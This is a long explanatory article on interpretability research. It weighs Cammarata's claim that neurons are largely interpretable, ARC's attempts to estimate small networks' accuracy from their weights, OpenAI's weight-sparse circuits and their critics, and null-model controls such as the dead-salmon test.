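After 2020, researchers assumed at every step that neurons were the wrong thing to interpret. On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected that assumption in an essay he describes as a working hypothesis. He thinks the famous examples of superposition were mistakes, some of them his own, and that researchers can study a network's neurons directly.

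He begins with the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He had seen the grid of images that excite it hundreds of times before he asked what they might all share. The answer was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also excite the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The pool table and the dobermann are stronger evidence than the cats and cars, because an explanation invented just to reconcile cats with cars would predict the other two correctly only by chance.

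On 30 October he revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V as the underlying feature they share, according to HeadTopics. This narrows the disagreement to why one neuron responds to both, since both sides accept that later layers can't distinguish a cat from a car using its activation alone. If the cause is superposition, the pairing is arbitrary, and later layers have to undo it to recover the car. If the cause is shape, the V is itself a useful clue that later layers can combine with wheels and windows. Shape would also mean that a network retrained from scratch should tend to group pointed things together again, whereas under superposition there is no reason to expect the same pair twice.

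Cammarata gives a similar account of the car circuit, which Olah and colleagues had used to introduce superposition. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from the dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so there was no hidden car feature. He also says it was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second.

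The remaining case is InceptionV1's last layer, where the early researchers could interpret almost no neurons. He attributes this to design faults that made the later layers overflow, and to poor tools that made the problem look worse. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its architecture, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition implies that a smaller network should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. He reports that the smaller networks instead learned coarser concepts, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds.

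The size experiment is his strongest argument because the two theories predict different outcomes. But it concerns redesigned networks, and the original design still produces untidy layers when he retrains it. For those layers, he relies on tracking the least legible neurons as they develop, which he says grow into reasonable neighbouring territory.

He calls this kind of growth recursive generalisation. A neuron first responds to one thing, then to related things, then to things related to those. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it combined a spelling pattern with an unrelated phrase. He and his colleagues had proposed the idea in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* in 2021,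 before he had watched neurons develop during training.

The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a passage describing another case, from a frontier language model. A neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led him back to "pr".

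Such stories are persuasive, but they also show how the hypothesis could become impossible to refute. He writes that calling a neuron polysemantic often means only that nobody has yet found the right explanation. But an ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two things, so a researcher who keeps looking for a link will rarely conclude that a neuron responds to unrelated things. Researchers can guard against this by writing the description down first and then testing it on inputs that were not used to produce it.

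### Why the percentages are not comparable

Newspaper accounts of the essay gave its numbers prominence, and put together they suggest an astonishing improvement in three years.

| Share | Network | Unit | What it takes to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | An automatic explanation predicts the neuron's activations well |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning |
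| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

Cammarata estimates that in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, another 7% of poles have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood.

The first two rows report different tests of the same network. The 1.7% comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI. GPT-4 read text that made a neuron fire and wrote an explanation. A model then used only that explanation to guess the neuron's activation on each word, and the researchers scored the guesses against the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. The 1.7% is the 5,203 neurons that scored above 0.7. The 70% refers to neurons judged to have one main meaning, a judgement Hindustan Times says he reached with the help of modern AI tools.

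The same neuron can pass one test and fail the other. Cammarata describes a neuron that fires strongly for Donald Trump and weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Someone looking for one main meaning would count it as a success. Under the 2023 test, an explanation that mentioned only Trump would score lower because it would wrongly predict no activation for the hats. A better AI model might raise the score by writing a fuller explanation, even if neither the neuron nor anyone's theory of neurons had changed.

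Sampling error is small, only about four percentage points either way with 500 neurons. The choice of standard matters far more, as he acknowledges in the essay, because the figures depend on how weak an activation one considers and what one is willing to call a single thing. When he examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, he put the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer to 97%.

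The third row changes the unit as well. A neuron in a modern language model multiplies two numbers that it computes from its input, a gate *g* and a second value *u*:

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g* / (1 + e^(−*g*))

The neuron is on when *g* is well above zero, where SiLU(*g*) is close to *g*, and almost off when *g* is well below zero, where SiLU(*g*) is close to zero. With *g* = 3, the activation is about 5.7 if *u* = 2 and about −5.7 if *u* = −2. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, so the two signs, each called a pole, push the model in opposite directions.

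Counting poles is reasonable, because positive and negative activations have opposite effects and may occur on different kinds of text. But a neuron whose positive pole responds to Colorado and whose negative pole responds to cookery would count as two clean poles, whereas an older study might have called it polysemantic. With 90% of poles clean, 81% of neurons would have two clean poles if each pole were clean independently of the other. GPT-2 XL has no gates, and its neurons' activations barely go below zero, so the distinction between poles and neurons hardly arises there.

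thezvi, who admired the essay, also points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not an apples-to-apples comparison. A fair one would give the new descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons to the 2023 scoring procedure. The share above 0.7 would probably rise a good deal, but nobody can infer from the published percentages how far.

### Enthusiasm and objections

In early reactions, Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, thought the essay might go down as a major moment in scientific history, and Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, called the day it was published possibly one of the most important in the history of deep learning. Ball was more careful in a longer piece, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he wrote that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about the neurons and wrong about what they imply. thezvi quotes an observer who said that people at OpenAI who don't work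 on interpretability were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was fine.

Commercial interests may have amplified the reaction. Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman took a particular interest in this work. These interests are a reason to give the praise less weight than the experiments, though they don't make the essay wrong.

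Neel Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports that he also doubts anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. The newspaper illustrates the danger with a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan for world domination whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks.

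The difficulty is real even though the example is absurd, since GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons. Cammarata argues that every neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as each word in a crossword limits the words that cross it, so the work should get easier as it proceeds. In the passages that thezvi reproduces, Cammarata even suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about. He calls the strongest version of this view, that neurons are most of what the field needs, highly speculative. So far he has shown legible neurons in many places, which is necessary for the crossword effect but doesn't demonstrate it.

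*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report that draws on coverage by MIT Technology Review, cites two other critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

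Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because they measure different things. Someone could name the main job of nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain how millions of them jointly produce an answer. Potts's complaint was fair to the essay as it stood in October, when the language-model figures came from preliminary audits and the technical paper had not yet come out.

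### The technical paper

That paper appeared on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its blocks of neurons. The 90% estimate came from a different model. They asked whether most activations matter, whether a neuron has few enough functions to list, and whether a description of those functions predicts what the neuron will do.

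Researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. If most weak activations are dispensable, researchers can concentrate on the strong ones, which are easier to describe.

For the second, they looked beyond the text that makes a neuron fire and traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for "tornado". Tigges and colleagues state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is a more guarded position than the title of the October essay suggests.

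Their third set of experiments bears most directly on Potts's objection. AI agents investigated each neuron and wrote a description, which other models then had to use. Given the description, a judge could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, because almost any sensible description would separate passages about Colorado from random text. Separating them from passages about Utah would be harder. In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that another model had guessed from the description. At high activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

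Most impressively, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An explanation merely stretched to fit a neuron's known examples would be unlikely to make that possible. Judged by prediction, the work is a real advance over the 2023 attempt to explain neurons automatically, but the two used different models and tests, so we can't say how large the advance is.

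The result about weak activations has turned out to be less general than it looked. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, late November 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons that a model needs falls as models get bigger, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but both figures are far above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. The number of neurons needed for each token rises with size, about twentyfold across the Gemma 3 family. Larger models may therefore have neater neurons and still leave an investigator with more to explain for each token. The author is pseudonymous and the post has had little scrutiny, but the measurement is simple enough for others to repeat.

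Researchers outside Goodfire have found support for the broader claim. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. It would seem polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

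Shone and Dunlap read these effects with the Jacobian lens, so any errors in that tool affect their percentage. They also answer a narrower question than Cammarata's, since someone who looks only at the inputs of a neuron that always promotes "John" still has no clear idea what it detects. But their result fits his suspicion that earlier researchers saw disorder partly because they looked at only one side of the neuron. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report a practical use for neurons, which can help an auditor find behaviours that further training has hidden in a model.

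### Was the earlier work misdirected?

Much of the earlier work would still hold even if the October essay is right about neurons. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, which has room for at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. Most neurons' outputs must therefore overlap, however tidy the neurons themselves are. The mathematics of the toy models describes when a network can tolerate such overlap, so it remains useful for studying the residual stream.

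Researchers would still use attribution graphs, but in a changed form. They built the replacement model because they believed the original model's neurons were unreadable. If they can read those neurons, they may be able to trace connections through the original model and do without the transcoder and its corrections. Tigges and colleagues already study neurons by looking at the earlier neurons that drive them and the later ones that respond, an approach that draws as much on the 2025 papers as on the 2020 work on circuits.

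Researchers would have to give up the belief that they must untangle a network before they can study it, a belief that led to a great deal of work. Google DeepMind's team alone worked on sparse autoencoders for most of a year. Some of the error was avoidable, because anyone could have looked in 2020. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata, after thousands of hours with the model, needed about five seconds to see the V. For six years, papers cited the car circuit while it remained the only example. Later work didn't expose the problem because it never tested the original examples. Toy networks show what can happen in some network, and an autoencoder will produce a dictionary whether or not InceptionV1 ever spread a car feature across its dog neurons. A series of papers can therefore build on one another while relying on an assumption that none of them tests.

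The detour away from neurons is easier to excuse in language models. Researchers had good reason to try something else when a rater couldn't form a hypothesis about the median neuron, and the agents that now write and test descriptions did not exist in 2023. Some researchers also kept studying neurons. Tigges and colleagues cite such studies from nearly every year since 2021, so there was still work on neurons to build on when better tools arrived.

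On balance, the correction counts as progress. It explains old observations that had seemed arbitrary, such as the cat-and-car neuron, and it has led to new predictions, some of which have held up in a language model. But it is incomplete because the most detailed evidence comes from one model and some neurons remain mixtures. Researchers don't yet know whether it improves on the method it would replace. They could test this by drawing attribution graphs for the same prompts with transcoder features and with neurons, then asking people who don't know which is which how often each kind of graph explains the answer. Anthropic estimated that graphs made with transcoder features do so for about one prompt in four.

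## How completely has any network or behaviour been explained?

Researchers have come closest to completely explaining networks that do one small task, such as adding two numbers. Even there, how complete an explanation looks depends heavily on what someone has to predict from it.

### Modular addition

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned to add whole numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. Clocks do the same with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

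The network had learned something very like a clock. It represented each number as an angle on a circle and added numbers by adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, and 2 is at 60 degrees. The network stored an angle x as the pair cos x and sin x, and combined two angles using the standard identities:

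cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network then scored every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the summed angle. The right answer has no gap and scores 1. On a single dial with 113 positions, the answers next to it would score 0.998, too close to separate reliably. The network therefore used several dials, on which the numbers go round at different speeds, and added the scores. An answer close to the right one on one dial is usually far from it on another. When Nanda and colleagues removed what the network computed with these dials, it no longer answered correctly, while removing the rest did little harm.

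Later that year Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn a different algorithm. These networks take the point midway between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 9 and 5 the midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling that gives 420 again. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The network has to rely on other dials for those pairs, so its confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are, unlike in the clock method.

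Small changes in a network's design could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks ran several methods side by side. The 2023 explanation still holds for the network Nanda and colleagues studied, but many other networks trained on the task don't work like a clock.

### Predicting accuracy from the weights

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed a much stricter test. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC acknowledges earlier attempts at full understanding, including the research on modular addition, but doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding most of these networks.

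For ARC, explaining a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. A mechanistic estimate is a number deduced from the network's structure, not extrapolated from examples of its behaviour. If a network has to choose among ten positions, estimating its accuracy at 10% without analysing it at all would be a mechanistic estimate, though a very poor one.

ARC judges estimates in two ways. One is to compare their squared error with that of random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting how often it is right. For a network that is right 95% of the time, 1,000 runs typically give an error of about 0.7 percentage points, and 100,000 runs about 0.07. An explanation matches sampling if a calculation based on it gets at least as close using the same amount of computation. Since one estimate could be right by luck, ARC averages the squared error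 over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights.

The other way is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how surprising the network's accuracy is to someone who has the explanation. Correctly guessing a coin toss counts as one bit of surprise. The total includes every check in the explanation that could have come out differently, plus any surprise that remains. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, which is roughly how far training had to narrow down the possible weights. An explanation that only lists cases scores badly because each case adds bits.

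### The ten-parameter network

ARC spent most of its effort on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest reads two numbers, so it only has to pick the smaller one. It reads them one at a time and updates a short list of activations **h** after each:

**h**₀ = 0

**h**ₜ₊₁ = relu(W**h**ₜ + **w**xₜ)

scores = V**h**₂

Here W, **w** and V hold the weights, and relu again sets negative numbers to zero. With two neurons, *u* and *v*, there are ten weights in all. ARC first rescales the neurons, which leaves the network's answers unchanged but turns the two weights in **w** into 1 and −1. Written out, the network is then:

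1. After the first number, *u*₁ = relu(x₀) and *v*₁ = relu(−x₀).
2. After the second, *u*₂ = relu(x₁ − *pu*₁ + *qv*₁) and *v*₂ = relu(−x₁ + *ru*₁ − *sv*₁).
3. The first position scores *au*₂ − *bv*₂ and the second scores −*cu*₂ + *dv*₂. The network picks the higher score.

All eight letters stand for positive weights. In the trained network, *p* and *s* are at most 1, while *q* and *r* are at least 1. If all eight were 1, the network would never make a mistake. Given 3 and then 5, it would compute *u*₁ = 3 and *v*₁ = 0, then *u*₂ = 2 and *v*₂ = 0. The scores would be 2 and −2, so it would correctly pick the first position.

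To see how close the trained weights come to this, let Δ be the second score minus the first. With A = *a* + *c* and B = *b* + *d*, it equals −A*u*₂ + B*v*₂. The network is right if Δ is negative whenever x₁ is larger and positive whenever x₀ is larger. A neuron with relu either outputs zero or passes its sum on unchanged, so Δ follows a simple linear formula as long as the same neurons stay on. There are six such regions:

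| x₀ | x₁ | Neurons on at the end | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above *r*x₀ | *u* | A(*p*x₀ − x₁) |
| Positive | Between *p*x₀ and *r*x₀ | Both | (A*p* + B*r*)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| Positive | Below *p*x₀ | *v* | B(*r*x₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Above *s*x₀ | *u* | A(*q*x₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Between *q*x₀ and *s*x₀ | Both | (A*q* + B*s*)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| Negative | Below *q*x₀ | *v* | B(*s*x₀ − x₁) |

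The network is always right in the four regions where only one neuron is on. In the top row, for example, x₁ is larger than *r*x₀ and therefore larger than both x₀ and *p*x₀, so Δ is negative, as it should be.

Mistakes can happen only in the two regions where both neurons are on, since these contain the line x₀ = x₁. If the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ were equal in size and opposite in sign there, Δ would be a multiple of x₀ − x₁ and the network would be perfect. In the trained network, their sizes match to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore changes its answer along a line with a slope of about 1 ± 1/2,048 instead of exactly 1, and it gets the pairs between that line and x₀ = x₁ wrong.

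These pairs form two thin wedges, one on each side of the origin. Near a slope of 1, a small change in slope turns a line by half as many radians, so each wedge is 1/4,096 of a radian wide and together they span 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws both numbers from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely. The error rate is 1/2,048 divided by the 2π radians in a full turn, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This calculation took only a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

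ARC counts the surprise in this explanation as follows:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one neuron on
- 22 bits for checking that the coefficients match to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the two remaining regions

The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC argues that this total plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. But ARC doesn't measure the optimisation separately, and the total depends on how concisely one writes the explanation. In the algebra above, the four comparisons that account for 4 bits already follow from the sizes of *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, so 36 bits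 are enough. The claim of full understanding is therefore partly a judgement, although anyone can check the predicted error rate.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has four neurons and 32 parameters. It takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, checking every region separately would have taken too many bits, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Their estimates roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, though ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than the smaller one. The researchers also learned enough from the analysis to build a better version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

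The researchers got stuck on a network with 16 neurons and 432 parameters, which takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so they looked for recognisable features instead, as most interpretability researchers would, and found them in five neurons. For example, neuron 7 holds roughly the largest number so far minus the latest one, and neuron 6 holds the same quantity but leaves out the number just before the latest. After 3, 7 and 5, neuron 7 holds 7 − 5 = 2, while neuron 6 leaves out the 7 and holds 5 − 5 = 0. The difference between the two values shows that the 7 was the largest.

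The researchers extended this idea into a hand-built network that is right 99% of the time, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to it. The trained network can't be a copy of the hand-built one, because it has only 16 neurons and the hand-built one uses 22. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections that are hard to analyse this way. The researchers also hadn't accounted for the errors in their approximations, which grow as the neurons become more complex. They understood a good deal about the network but couldn't use that understanding to estimate its accuracy adequately. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling here as a major breakthrough, and invited others to try.

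Two readers attempted the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a formula for the activity of four neurons, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% on some subsets of the data. But the reader had not examined much of the rest of the network and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

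The other, Martin Keane, found that the network's state rotates steadily as it processes its input, like a clock hand, and that the angle encodes the position. A smaller adjustment depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Another commenter asked whether he could turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing such patterns from the weights; he had only observed them in the activations. Keane replied that he was getting close and posted further analysis, but wasn't sure it did what the commenter had asked. When ARC announced a contest later in 2026, it still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

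### Networks with random weights

ARC has meanwhile tried an easier problem, untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which it published in May 2026, describes a method that never runs the network. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the mean, variance and finer details of each layer's activations from those of the layer before.

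For a given depth, this method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of neurons in each layer. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. With about as much computation as N samples need, it sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30%. N samples would almost always miss such events, and the failures that most worry safety researchers may be just as rare.

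The method works because activations in a wide random network stay close to a normal distribution. Training makes them depart from that distribution in particular ways that the method doesn't track. ARC hopes to track these departures by following how a network's structure develops during training. But one ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

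Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. In the first phase of ARC's contest, the random networks were 32 layers deep, and the best entries mostly used variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like ARC's a better chance, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

### Explaining one behaviour at a time

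Most interpretability researchers instead try to explain one behaviour of a larger network. In the standard example, from 2022, researchers studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". The next word should be "Anna", the indirect object. Some attention heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice, others use this to direct attention away from "Tom", and a last group copies the remaining name into the answer.

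Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that this circuit contains over two dozen heads and that the researchers didn't try to explain the MLP blocks. Each head has 64 channels, the individual numbers it works with, so the circuit includes more than 1,500 channels. The researchers described what each group of heads does, but not how the channels inside a head do it.

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published much smaller circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many parts of the network.

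They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest circuit that kept the average loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. It tested each circuit with the training-data averages described earlier. At any loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact also severely damaged performance on its task.

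One circuit predicts the quotation mark that closes a Python string, which must match the one that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP block detects both single and double quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string is about to end, an attention head attends to the position where the first neuron fired and copies the second neuron's value from there, which makes the matching mark more likely. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections between them. The nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where these read from or write to the residual stream.

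| Behaviour | Network | Main parts of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (2022) | Existing dense model | Over two dozen heads of 64 channels each |
| Closing a string (2025) | Trained to be sparse | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels |
| Tracking a variable's type (2025) | Trained to be sparse | 7 attention channels in 2 heads |

The third task is perhaps the fairest comparison with the indirect-object circuit, because the model has to identify which earlier part of the text a name refers to. If a program creates a variable as a set, a later line should add to it with ".add", whereas a string needs "+=". The model copies the variable's name to the place where the program created the variable, then uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

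Another circuit led to a correct prediction. One model determines whether a list is nested inside another by detecting opening brackets and averaging the result over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model failed on long lists, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. A confirmed prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's small size.

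The explanations are far from complete. The four main parts of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of its nodes mean exactly the same thing across all the training data, but others do not. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took roughly a day each. Gao concedes that randomly chosen neurons and connections in the model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) addresses this gap by trying to explain single weights across the full training data instead of one task.

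### Models built to be interpretable

OpenAI's results show that models can be trained to have simple circuits, but not that the models people use have them. Developers couldn't simply switch to sparse models, which Gao and colleagues call extremely inefficient to train and run and consider unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The team also had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

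They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations from one model to the other at each layer. The training pushed the sparse model to work in such a way that a computation could start in one model, cross a bridge and continue in the other with little change to the answer. A sparse model that did this perfectly could serve as a readable substitute for the dense one. The results were preliminary, and, as with attribution graphs, a substitute can compute the same answers in a different way. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to the heavy extra computation needed to train sparse models, and propose a way to extract circuits from dense models that are already trained.

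A more serious problem is that the search for a small circuit can produce one the model doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) trained small sparse models on children's stories and mostly reproduced OpenAI's finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then used the search procedure on a nonsense task, in which "when leo went to the woods" should continue with "is", and the same sentence about Rita with "when". It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. This was only about three times as many nodes as the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed.

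He also used a simplified version of the indirect-object task, with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". He ran the circuit search only on sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit could get these right by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The complete model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been relying mainly on the second rule. But the search often returned circuits that followed the second rule and failed on nearly all of the same-gender sentences.

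In other cases, a node detected one thing in the circuit and something else in the full model. One commenter on Drori's post suggested that this happens because a procedure that can choose which of many components to remove can pick ones whose effects happen to cancel out, leaving a small remainder that gives the right answer. The commenter proposed a harder test, in which an adversary chooses which components outside the circuit to remove and tries to make the circuit fail.

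Drori's models had only two layers, and he replaced removed activations with zero, whereas OpenAI used averages. He switched to zeros because they gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they gave circuits of about 100 nodes for matching pronouns. His results undermine circuit size as a measure of progress. Given these differences, though, they don't show that OpenAI's string-closing circuit is wrong, especially as Gao and colleagues checked their interpretations by changing individual activations.

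### Grounds for optimism and pessimism

An optimist can point out that circuits for roughly comparable behaviours shrank from over 1,500 channels to a handful in three years, and that one of the new circuits revealed a weakness in ordinary models. Gao expects researchers to learn from small models how to understand larger ones. He thinks they would learn a lot from an interpretable GPT-1 about building an interpretable GPT-2. Size may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. Gao and colleagues got smaller circuits from wider models of equal ability, and ARC's method for random networks improves with width. A tiny network has to fit its task into very few neurons, which could make it harder to understand for its size than a large one.

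A pessimist would focus on the number 432. ARC argues that a complete explanation of a large language model must cover how it does the tasks in ARC's collection, since such models can do them easily. ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems by running it, but can't predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers at about 10%. Commenting on Gao's announcement of the sparse circuits, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the goals behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

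The optimist and the pessimist also measure different things. Gao and colleagues chose which behaviours to explain and could ignore everything else in the network. ARC has to account for the whole network, including its mistakes, and small errors in many neurons can ruin an estimate even if the description of each neuron is roughly right. Researchers could therefore know a lot about a network and still fail ARC's test. Passing the test wouldn't guarantee that any human understood the network, either. *Competing with sampling*, an earlier account of ARC's approach, allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, provided that an algorithm can use it.

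Researchers could combine the two approaches by applying ARC's test to a sparse circuit. They would try to calculate, from the nine connections that close a string, how often the complete model chooses the wrong quotation mark, and then compare the result with the rate measured by sampling. A good estimate would show that the circuit accounts for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. If the estimate were poor, they would first examine some of the 32 connections left out of the explanation.

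## Do the findings survive controls?

A method can produce a convincing explanation of a network in which there is nothing to explain. Drori's circuit search, for example, found a small, accurate circuit for a nonsense task. Researchers usually check for such false findings by running the method on a null model, most often a network with random weights, to see whether it still finds an explanation. They have also repeated analyses from different random starting points and searched tiny networks for every explanation that fits.

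### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis went wrong because it tested many spots without correcting for chance. If researchers test 1,000 spots that contain only noise, and accept any result that noise would produce 5% of the time, about 50 spots will pass.

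*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recreates this mistake in BERT, an early language model, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and found patterns of activation that correlated with positive or negative reviews. A standard correction for the number of patterns tested would remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the random network's activations also did better than guessing, and the correction doesn't account for that result.

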